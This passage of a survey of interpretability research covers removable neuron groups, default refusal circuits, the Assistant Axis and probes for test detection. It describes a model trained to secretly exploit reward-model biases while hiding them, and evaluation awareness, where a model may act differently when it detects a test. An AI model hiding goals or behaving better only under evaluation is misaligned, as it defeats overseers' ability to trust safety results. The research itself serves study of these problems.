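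### Which abilities can be removed alone

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) ran this kind of test on three chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared dividing text by language (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) with dividing it by school subject (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social science, and elementary science).

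For each neuron they calculated the share of its activity that fell in each domain:

*share* = average activity on this domain / sum of its average activity on all four

A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% in each domain. The researchers set aside the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, then switched off the 2% with the highest share for one domain. They measured the damage to every domain and subtracted the damage from switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

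Languages were almost completely separable. Removing a language's neurons raised the loss on that language by an average of 1.8 to 3.4, depending on the model, while the average change on the other three languages was at most 0.06 in either direction. In the largest model, Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 0.013 on English text and by 8.58 on Chinese text, which makes the right Chinese token about 5,300 times less likely on average.

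Subjects did not separate as clearly as languages did. No neuron had a share above 60% for any subject, although a probe could identify the subject of a question more than 85% of the time. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others. The researchers describe this pattern of damage as flat, which is a little too strong, since there was some selectivity, though far less than for languages. The language and subject results are also on different scales, because the first measures prediction of running text and the second measures multiple-choice answers.

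Neurons that separate cleanly between four domains can still be needed for a fifth. The code neurons are separable from English text but not from mathematical reasoning. Removing them lowered accuracy on maths word problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the Chinese neurons also lowered accuracy by 10 points. The test used only 150 problems, so small differences mean little, but the effect of removing the code neurons was large in all three models.

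Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to training data. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, so training on each adjusts different neurons. Biology and physics questions share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so training on either adjusts the same neurons. On this account, removable groups of neurons form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level".

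This is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not train any models on differently divided data. They also attribute differences between the models to how much Chinese mathematics each one presumably saw in training. Alternatively, many of the language neurons may simply help produce the words. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, and a model that can't write Chinese characters will fail to predict Chinese text even if its knowledge of Chinese grammar is intact. A direct test would be to train two models on the same biology texts, rewritten for one model in a vocabulary that no other subject uses, and then compare how easily biology can be removed from each.

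### Models trained to keep abilities apart

Researchers can also train models to keep abilities in separate parts of the network. These models serve as positive controls because they show the effect of removing an ability that has its own part.

Normally, every training example can adjust every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the whole network process each example but controlled which weights the example could adjust. They added extra neurons to a small model trained on children's stories and directed learning about forests and trees towards those neurons. They then deleted the added neurons and retrained the model briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

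When some of the forest stories had no label, this method removed the ability more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. Cloud and colleagues explain this by what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons hold useful features, they also help to predict the unlabelled stories, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features. The method also worsened performance on other stories, and the decline grew with the amount of data they routed.

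In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary educational text. They then retrained the model briefly on ordinary text, and on two of the biology texts to see whether the knowledge would come back. After retraining, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The deleted neurons held something specific to biology, but the rest of the model could not work properly without them until it was retrained.

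*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, deals with this problem during training. In each layer of a model with 254 million parameters, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Wikipedia articles labelled as biology could adjust only these reserved parts. For a sample of other articles, the researchers switched off the reserved parts so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Most articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

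They express the damage as a compute penalty. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1% of the training compute. For comparison, they trained some models on data without the biology articles, and others on data that also lacked the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Test articles | Reserved parts removed | Trained without biology | Trained without biology and related subjects |
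|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Related subjects | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models received the same amount of training on fewer subjects. Removing the reserved parts took out slightly more biology knowledge than filtering did. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain an ordinary model's performance, compared with 13 million for a model that had its biology knowledge suppressed after normal training.

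The 99% figure overstates the effect of the removal, because the model already had a penalty of 85% on biology beforehand. Confining biology to so few parts had largely prevented the model from learning it. A looser version, with more reserved neurons and fewer restrictions on what biology articles could adjust, had a penalty of 30% before removal and 88% after. This version is a better example of a working module, because the model had the ability and then lost most of it. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, and their models are far smaller than current ones.

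Weight-sparse transformers separate computations without labels. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

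On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. Each circuit could do its task when the researchers held every other part of the model at its average value, and the model did much worse on the task without the circuit. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has only nine connections. An early MLP block detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and a later attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

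The parts of a small circuit may also serve other tasks. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are not involved in this task. Some of these parts also respond to other things in ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in weight-sparse models can be explained, far more than in dense models, but an interpretable weight, like an interpretable neuron, can still serve several tasks. Gao and colleagues call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

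Mixture-of-experts models look modular by design, since they route different tokens through different weights. This routing doesn't by itself separate abilities, because the router normally learns whatever division helps prediction, and all tokens usually share the same attention layers. If developers instead assign each expert to a labelled domain, switching off an expert gives roughly the model they would have had without that domain's data, provided the labels are good. When Cloud and colleagues gave forest stories their own expert but left some of them unlabelled, the expert for all other stories also learned about forests, so deleting the forest expert no longer removed the model's ability with forest stories.

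## Default behaviour and what switches it off

A model follows a default behaviour unless something in the prompt calls for a different one, whereas it uses grammar or arithmetic when a task requires it.

### Defaults and frequent answers

A computation is a default if it is active without any specific cause in the prompt and stops when another part of the model suppresses it. A default is easy to confuse with a frequent answer. A model that declines 90% of questions does not refuse by default if an unfamiliar name triggers each refusal. Another model might refuse by default but still answer 95% of questions, because it starts to refuse every question and cancels the refusal when it recognises the subject.

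Two invented models show how to test for this. Each declines to answer whenever its score is above zero:

default model: *score* = 4 − *r*

triggered model: *score* = *u*

Here *r* measures recognition and is 0 for an unknown athlete and 6 for a famous one, while *u* measures unfamiliarity and is 4 for the unknown athlete and 0 for the famous one. Both models decline the question about the unknown athlete, with scores of 4, and answer the one about the famous athlete, with scores of −2 and 0. If a researcher sets *r* to 0 on the question about the famous athlete, the default model declines to answer, while the triggered model declines only if the researcher raises *u*.

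### The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to look for such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and answered that it had no definite record of him. The same question about Michael Jordan got the answer "Basketball". The graphs suggest the following steps:

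1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model to begin with an apology. This seems to happen on any chat prompt.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which add to this push. They also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.
3. Features related to sport push the model to name one. For Batkin, the push towards an apology is stronger.
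4. For Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model names his sport.

The default therefore applies only in a chat, where the "can't answer" features can activate without a specific trigger in the question.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features in the model. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes began its answer with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The invented default model predicts this pattern, although a hesitant first word is a weaker result than a refusal.

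Other results fit this account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal. The "known answer" features may still have been suppressing the "can't answer" features, or the link between unknown names and refusal may be weaker than the graph implies. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes.

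### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The circuit can fail when the model recognises a person but lacks the answer to a question about them. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their group, and it replied that it could not confidently name one. When they asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

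The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson. Activating them made the model invent a paper, and activating them more strongly increased the effect. For Karpathy, several of the features active for Jordan were weakly active. When the researchers inhibited them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. So Karpathy's name seems to have switched off the default without supplying an answer, and the model then produced a plausible guess.

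Errors about familiar subjects may also be harder to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that training models to decline when they lack an answer generalizes poorly to false answers tied to a familiar subject, with refusal rates of only 28% and 33%. It attributes this to the varied internal states behind such errors, which share no consistent pattern that could trigger a refusal.

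### Entity recognition in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, earlier found recognition signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In sparse autoencoders trained on the base models, which had no chat training, they found one feature active almost only on known entities and another active almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

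These directions also control refusals in the chat model. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Changing the weights to stop every part of the model from writing along this direction greatly reduced refusals. Chat training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was also about twice as long as the model's own activation vector.

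Adding the known-entity direction, however, reduced refusals only slightly. An unfamiliarity signal that triggers refusals would produce the same pattern, so these experiments are weaker evidence that refusal is the default than the ones on Haiku.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the directions affect factual recall. In Gemma, some later attention heads move facts from the entity's last token to the position where the answer begins. Steering towards "unknown" made these heads attend less to the entity, even when the model could normally recall facts about it. The switch may therefore keep the model from retrieving a fact, rather than only outweighing the fact at the output.

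### Which behaviour is the default?

Later work suggests that the default differs between models. Kazei (*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, 2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Kazei found a sparse autoencoder feature for the words that open a refusal, but no comparable feature for wrong answers. The search covered only one autoencoder, which captured about half the variation in the activations studied. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and needs a cue to abstain, the reverse of the pattern in Haiku. Kazei also concludes that later training probably determines which behaviour is the default.

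Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. But this rate doesn't show whether Llama declines by default, because a model that answers by default but has a sensitive trigger for recent dates could decline just as often.

The Qwen experiments also show that a refusal direction may control little. Kazei added such a direction to the model's activations once, just before the model began responding to questions it normally got wrong. With a vector 0.9 times as long as the average activation, 97% of the responses opened with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% were refusals. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, gave about the same refusal rate.

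Steering Qwen the opposite way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of previously correct answers stayed correct. The direction in Qwen therefore affects how the answer begins without changing the stored facts. In Gemma, by contrast, the unknown-entity direction affects the heads that retrieve facts. The two interventions act at different places, so both mechanisms could exist in one model.

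Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind this choice in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used answerable questions along with unanswerable ones, which either had no definite answer or came with too little information. They measured the model's preference just before it began to write:

*margin* = highest logit of any token that starts an answer − highest logit of any token that starts an abstention

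The model preferred to answer (a margin above zero) on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues then learned a gate for every head and MLP block, and selected the components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close, or closed despite pressure to open, a median of 5.2% of the total. Pushes towards answering built up through most of the network, while pushes towards abstaining mostly came in the last fifth and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering.

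The ablations complicate the apparent pattern of a default of answering with a late correction. Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more, as that pattern predicts: 17.1% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and 7.8% changed the other way. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components should have made the models answer less, but 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way. It also reduced the margin's ability to separate answerable from unanswerable questions much more than removing random components did. The "commitment-promoting" components therefore apparently help to tell the two kinds of question apart, and do not simply push the models to answer. A push that acts in earlier layers is also not necessarily a default, because a specific feature of the question can trigger an early computation too.

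### Other reasons to decline

If a model had a module for missing knowledge, a researcher could change it without affecting other reasons to abstain. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested this in Qwen3-4B with ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests. They built pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, "Starlight Reverie". They then averaged the difference in activations over 64 pairs to get one direction for each reason.

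Adding or subtracting these directions in the middle layers made the model abstain more or less often, while random vectors had no effect. Each direction also changed how often the model abstained for the other reasons. This is evidence against a module that handles only missing knowledge, and is consistent with a shared mechanism for abstaining that several recognisers can switch on. However, the shared part may only prepare the opening words of a refusal, which all three cases need.

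A model can also say it doesn't know something that it does know. In a short case study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when it was given no role or told to be a graduate student.

The attribution graph leads from "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for speaking as a child, and then to "I don't know" features. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" adds to the effect. This feature is also active when the model plays a graduate student, so it does not cause a refusal on its own. It is inactive when the preschool character is asked for the square root of 25, which the character answers, but activating it there made a refusal more likely. The refusal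 seems to depend on both the character and the difficulty of the problem. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single graph and does not establish whether these features are the same ones that respond to Michael Batkin.

In the opposite mismatch, which is common, a model's activations distinguish an unanswerable question but the model answers it anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe separates answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy (averaged over the two kinds), but the model correctly abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. A probe for whether the model correctly abstains reaches at most 74.1%. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answers lie slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end than those it declines.

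Answerability and abstention therefore seem to be encoded separately in this model. But the evidence comes only from probes. Many of the unanswerable questions are subjective or hypothetical, while the answerable ones come from factual question sets, so the probe may be detecting a question's style rather than its answerability. If so, the model may have no usable signal that it lacks an answer, rather than a signal that its abstention mechanism fails to use.

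### The default character

Chat models also have a default character, usually a helpful AI assistant, which they can set aside to play a pirate or a preschool student. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks this character in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its activations for each role. The axis is a simple difference:

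*axis* = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the roles

It is close to the main direction along which the roles vary, with consultants and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. The default Assistant is almost at the extreme of this direction, but well inside the range of roles on the next nine directions.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim a human life or a new name. When steered this way while playing an economist, Qwen 3 32B claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering base models towards the Assistant end of the same axis brings out helpful human roles such as therapists and consultants. As with Gemma's entity directions, chat training seems to have built on something already present in the base models.

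The default is fairly easy to disturb. In simulated conversations, requests for code or editing kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a floor, *τ*, under the activation's position along the axis. If *h* is the activation and *v* the axis scaled to length 1, then

new *h* = *h* + max(0, *τ* − *h* · *v*) *v*

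With a floor of 5, an activation of 2 is raised to 5 and an activation of 7 is unchanged. Applying the floor to several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful character, without lowering overall scores on four tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

When a model plays a character, the character could replace the Assistant or be added to it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B when it answered normally, played one of four characters, or wrote a story. A feature that makes the model acknowledge the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the Assistant and for each character, including a dog. Features for the Assistant's traits were almost absent from the stories.

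The researchers also found features that seem to switch on more immersed speech. One was active in 8% of normal answers and at least 90% of in-character answers. When they suppressed it and a related feature, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray someone. So in Gemma, a role seems to leave much of the default behaviour active and add an override to it, at least for the four characters they tested.

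### Is the Assistant Axis a module?

A direction can track a character, and shifting a model along it can change the model's behaviour, even if the direction is not the part that produces the character. The Assistant Axis is an average difference, so it may combine tone, vocabulary and several separate computations that usually change together.

The axis would count as a module only if it were specific to the Assistant character. The preserved test scores are weaker evidence of this than they seem. The floor only raises activations to a level typical of the Assistant, so it changes little when the model is already answering a maths question as the Assistant. The scores show that this intervention is mostly harmless, but maths may still use the direction.

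*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a harder test, removing the Assistant Axis altogether and measuring how far models defer to the sources a prompt cites. Deference changed by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the direction for authority was nearly at right angles to the axis. This is good evidence that the axis is separate from one other behaviour, but for it to count as a module, removing it would have to leave many other behaviours similarly unaffected.

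The character may not have a single direction, either. Lu and colleagues think it likely that a straight line misses some of what makes up the Assistant, and that some of it is in the weights and never appears as a distinct activation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.97 for English and 0.89 for Swahili, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference between languages.

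A floor set for English would also raise the default state in all 30 other languages, even though the model is already acting as the Assistant in them. The practical difference between the languages' axes is smaller than the angles between them suggest. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant in nine languages, using a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis.

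## Recognising the format of a prompt

The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku applies in a chat but not in plain text, so something in the model must respond to the chat format. One part might recognise the format and pass the result on, or many parts might each respond slightly to the format as they process the rest of the prompt.

### Three claims about format

The statement that a model recognises a format can mean three things:

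1. A probe can read the format from the model's activations.
2. Changing the format changes what the model does.
3. One part of the network detects the format, and that part's output causes the change.

The first claim is nearly always true. A multiple-choice question contains option letters that a plain question lacks, and a model that kept no trace of them could not answer "C". The second claim can be tested without looking inside the network. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether they were similar.

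Only the third claim describes a module, and the first two together do not establish it. The behaviour may change because of some other difference between the two prompts, even if a probe can read the format perfectly. To test the third claim, a researcher has to intervene on the supposed recogniser.

The result may also hold for only one kind of prompt. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines features for names in the indirect-object task. When the same task was framed differently in the prompt, the features' activations fell by only 10–20%, but the effect of ablating them fell by an average of 50%. The model's answer depended less on the features even though they still detected the names.

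Other features respond to what a prompt asks for, regardless of the wording. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature associated with step-by-step reasoning that also responds to "Explain how", "Solve carefully" and "Think". Some of these prompts activated the feature more strongly than an explicit request to reason step by step, but did not make the answers more accurate.

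### A goal tied to the chat format

The strongest case for a format switch comes from a model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores their responses. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on fictional documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to keep quiet about them. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents. For instance, it would follow a poem with a second poem about having written the first.

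Lindsey and colleagues examined this model with attribution graphs. They found a feature that is active in ordinary text almost only when the text mentions the study or its biases. When they gave the model 100 short questions and statements in chat format, the feature was active on all 100. Without the chat formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. Five related features were active on 19–100% of the chat prompts and on at most 3% of the plain ones.

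In the graphs, these bias features receive input from features for human–assistant dialogue. They are active throughout a conversation, but the behaviour they produce depends on the topic:

- In a request for a poem, they combine with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of a second poem from about 48% to 12%.
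- In a question about law schools, they combine with features for law. The model ended 42% of 50 sampled answers by telling the user to call 9-1-1 about crimes, and 56% by encouraging the user to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

This resembles the formula for defaults and overrides, with the chat format opening a gate and the topic selecting the override. Training seems to have created the connection between the chat format and the concept, since the two have no natural link and the dictionary of features used to find the concept came from ordinary text.

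One of the trained behaviours works differently. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths led directly to "chocolate" from recipe features, including features for herbs normally unrelated to chocolate. The model was trained on this bias and had apparently learned a direct link from recipes to chocolate alongside the general strategy.

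Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Even a weak path can determine the answer when the logits are close. For example, if the direct paths add 3 to the logit for "chocolate", the bias path adds 1, and "vegetables" has a logit of 3.5, removing the bias path's contribution changes the answer. However, steering against a feature can push its activation below zero, so the answer may depend on the feature less than the experiment suggests.

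These experiments show that the bias features help cause the behaviour and are active almost only in chats. They are less direct evidence about the recogniser itself, which would be the dialogue features that feed the bias features. A researcher could test the dialogue features by suppressing them in a chat, or by activating them on the same question in plain text. Either intervention would probably affect much else, because dialogue features also feed the "can't answer" default. The dialogue features may be better described as a shared recogniser that many chat behaviours use.

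### One judgement, two forms of answer

Format can also mean the form of the answer. To answer a multiple-choice question about Australia's capital, a model has to find "Canberra" and then convert it to the letter of the matching option, such as "C". If different parts of the model carry out these two steps, the part that finds "Canberra" should also be used when the question has no answer options.

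Feldhus and colleagues tested a similar division in five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged the same texts with either a rating from 1 to 5 or a label such as "Yes" or "No". The researchers traced a circuit for each form of answer. They call the parts in both circuits the "Latent Evaluator" and the parts in only one the "Task Formatters". On a grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed were shared, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only labels.

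They then copied the shared parts' activations from a prompt that deserved the top rating into a prompt that would normally get a negative label. If those parts carry the judgement in a form that both formatters can use, the label should become positive. This happened in Qwen2.5-7B at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks and 66% of the time on the fifth. The model never answered "5", so the transfer carried over the judgement but not the answer format.

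The other models were much less consistent. Gemma-3-27B changed its answer in 97% of cases on sentence similarity, but in at most about 5% on each of the other four tasks. Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 25%. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that a formatter choosing among three labels spreads the transferred judgement too thinly for any label to win. That could explain the failures on three-label tasks, but Gemma-3-27B also failed every time on the grammar task, which has two labels. The researchers acknowledge that the shared parts may instead represent the judgement differently in the two formats.

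Ablating the shared parts ruined the models' judgements. In four of the five models, it generally lowered scores on knowledge tests less than ablating a random set of the same size. The drop was still large in Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78% to 48%, compared with a fall to 20% after the random ablation. The shared parts in that model included nine whole MLP blocks, which probably do much besides judging. The clearest evidence for separate formatters would be that removing the heads for one form of answer leaves the other form working.

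### Recognising a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or is in deployment, where real people use it. If a model behaved better when it detected a test, safety results would be misleading. Several groups have trained probes that separate test prompts from users' messages, but test prompts also have numbered options and fixed layouts, so the probes may be detecting the format.

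Suppose a probe computes

*score* = *a* × *format* + *b* × *purpose*

where *format* is 1 for a benchmark layout and 0 for a casual message, and *purpose* is 1 for a test and 0 for deployment. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions.) If the training data contains only tests in benchmark format and casual messages from users, the two variables always have the same value. A probe with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 then gives exactly the same scores as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. To tell them apart, a researcher needs tests that look casual and user requests that look like benchmarks.

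Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built all four combinations. For user requests in benchmark format, a language model rewrote real users' messages as multiple-choice or structured problems. For casual tests, Devbunova took the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark of conversational reasoning. The standard probe learned from only the two usual combinations, and the paired probe learned from all four. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as an evaluation:

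| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the format almost exclusively. It wasn't responding to formal language, because rewriting the users' messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. It wasn't responding to length either, because Devbunova had matched length in the training data.

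The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because its test and training prompts came from the same four sources, which it could have learned to recognise. It labelled every opening line of a dialogue as an evaluation, even though such lines give a reader little reason to suspect a test. Presumably it had learned what prompts from that collection look like. The result shows that the activations contain information beyond the prompt's format, but that information may not be about the prompt's purpose.

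### From format to context

Models' own answers about whether a prompt is a test have the same weakness. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts. They measured success as the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.71, and people scored 0.82. The best score on Devbunova's four combinations was only 0.62, and some models that had done well on transcripts fell to chance, such as Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which dropped from 0.68 to 0.51.

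Larger models may rely less on surface cues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to decide whether a prompt was a test and explain why. Another model sorted the explanations by their main reason. In the three smallest models, over 90% of the explanations cited the task's format or artificial-looking content, such as placeholder names. In the two largest, about 63% did, while 35% were based on recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about why someone would send such a prompt.

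The content of the prompts accounts for more of the change than their format, which the paper's title emphasises. Between the three smallest models and the two largest, explanations citing artificial content fell from an average of 54% to 32%, while those citing format fell from 39% to 31%. These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be the ones that produced the answer. In a separate analysis of which tokens influenced the answer, the cues were also less concentrated in a larger model. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in Phi-3 Mini, compared with 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

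Singh and Chaudhary also rewrote prompts to look like real requests, which changed the label from "evaluation" to "deployment" 54% of the time in the three smallest models and 44% in the two largest. Steering the activations changed it 19% of the time in the smallest models and 40% in the largest. This fits a shift, as models get larger, from surface cues towards an internal representation that a single direction can influence. But the rewriting also added realistic names and settings, so it changed the context along with the format, and the experiment measured only what the models said about the prompt.

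### One ability or several?

If one module recognised tests, different measures of evaluation awareness should correlate across models. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures, and only 1 of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. Models that were better at identifying tests changed their answers less when a harmful request was misleadingly framed, for example as hypothetical. Success on transcripts was unrelated to success on Devbunova's combinations, or to how well a probe could detect the distinction in the activations.

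They conclude that evaluation awareness consists of several abilities. This may be right, but many models scored close to chance on some measures, and differences between near-chance scores are mostly noise. The measures would therefore correlate weakly even if they all depended on a single ability. Comparisons between models also cannot show which parts of any one model produce evaluation awareness.

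Evidence from within models supports the same conclusion. Rewording questions cut Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at recognising tests from 58% to 34%, but a probe trained on the original wording still separated tests from deployment almost perfectly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Their probes scored above 0.7 at the best layer of each model, but at least 94% of the models' responses showed no sign that the model had noticed a test. A prompt's probe score also barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. In four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no higher than for random directions.

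### What the interventions change

Most of these findings concern information that a probe can read or that a model reports. The interventions support narrower claims:

| Study | Read from activations or answers | Changed by intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Devbunova | Benchmark format, and possibly purpose | No intervention on the network |
| Singh and Chaudhary | Models' stated reasons for suspecting a test | Whether the model labels a prompt as a test |
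| Nayan and colleagues | Test or deployment, even after rewording | Labels and harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Heidari and colleagues | Test or deployment in six models | How strongly responses mention being tested |

Heidari and colleagues built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with frames such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In three of the four models they steered, adding the evaluator side raised the average score for mentioning a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction can influence what a model says, even though its normal level hardly predicts this. However, the direction might simply make the model talk about evaluators, because it was built from prompts that mention them.

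Nayan and colleagues also measured safety. Steering Llama at three layers together changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no such effect. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe. Telling models that a grader would assess their response had the opposite effect, lowering average compliance with harmful requests across 35 models from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real also lowered it, to 12.2%. The vector therefore does not seem to reproduce the effect of a test cue, although the comparison is loose because it sets one model against an average.

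A steering vector can also change how safely a model behaves without changing whether it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the vector may overlap with a direction for refusal. Evaluation awareness and refusals would then change together even if neither caused the other. Measures of awareness also respond to other features. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), adding features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness in GPT-OSS-20B about as much as adding features for scheming did.

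Models with a known response to tests are better to study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that adds a marker to its output when a prompt seems to be an evaluation. Stating in the instructions that the prompt was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but steering vectors had weaker effects. The vectors therefore capture at most part of the mechanism by which that statement controls the behaviour.

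### Why template tokens carry so much

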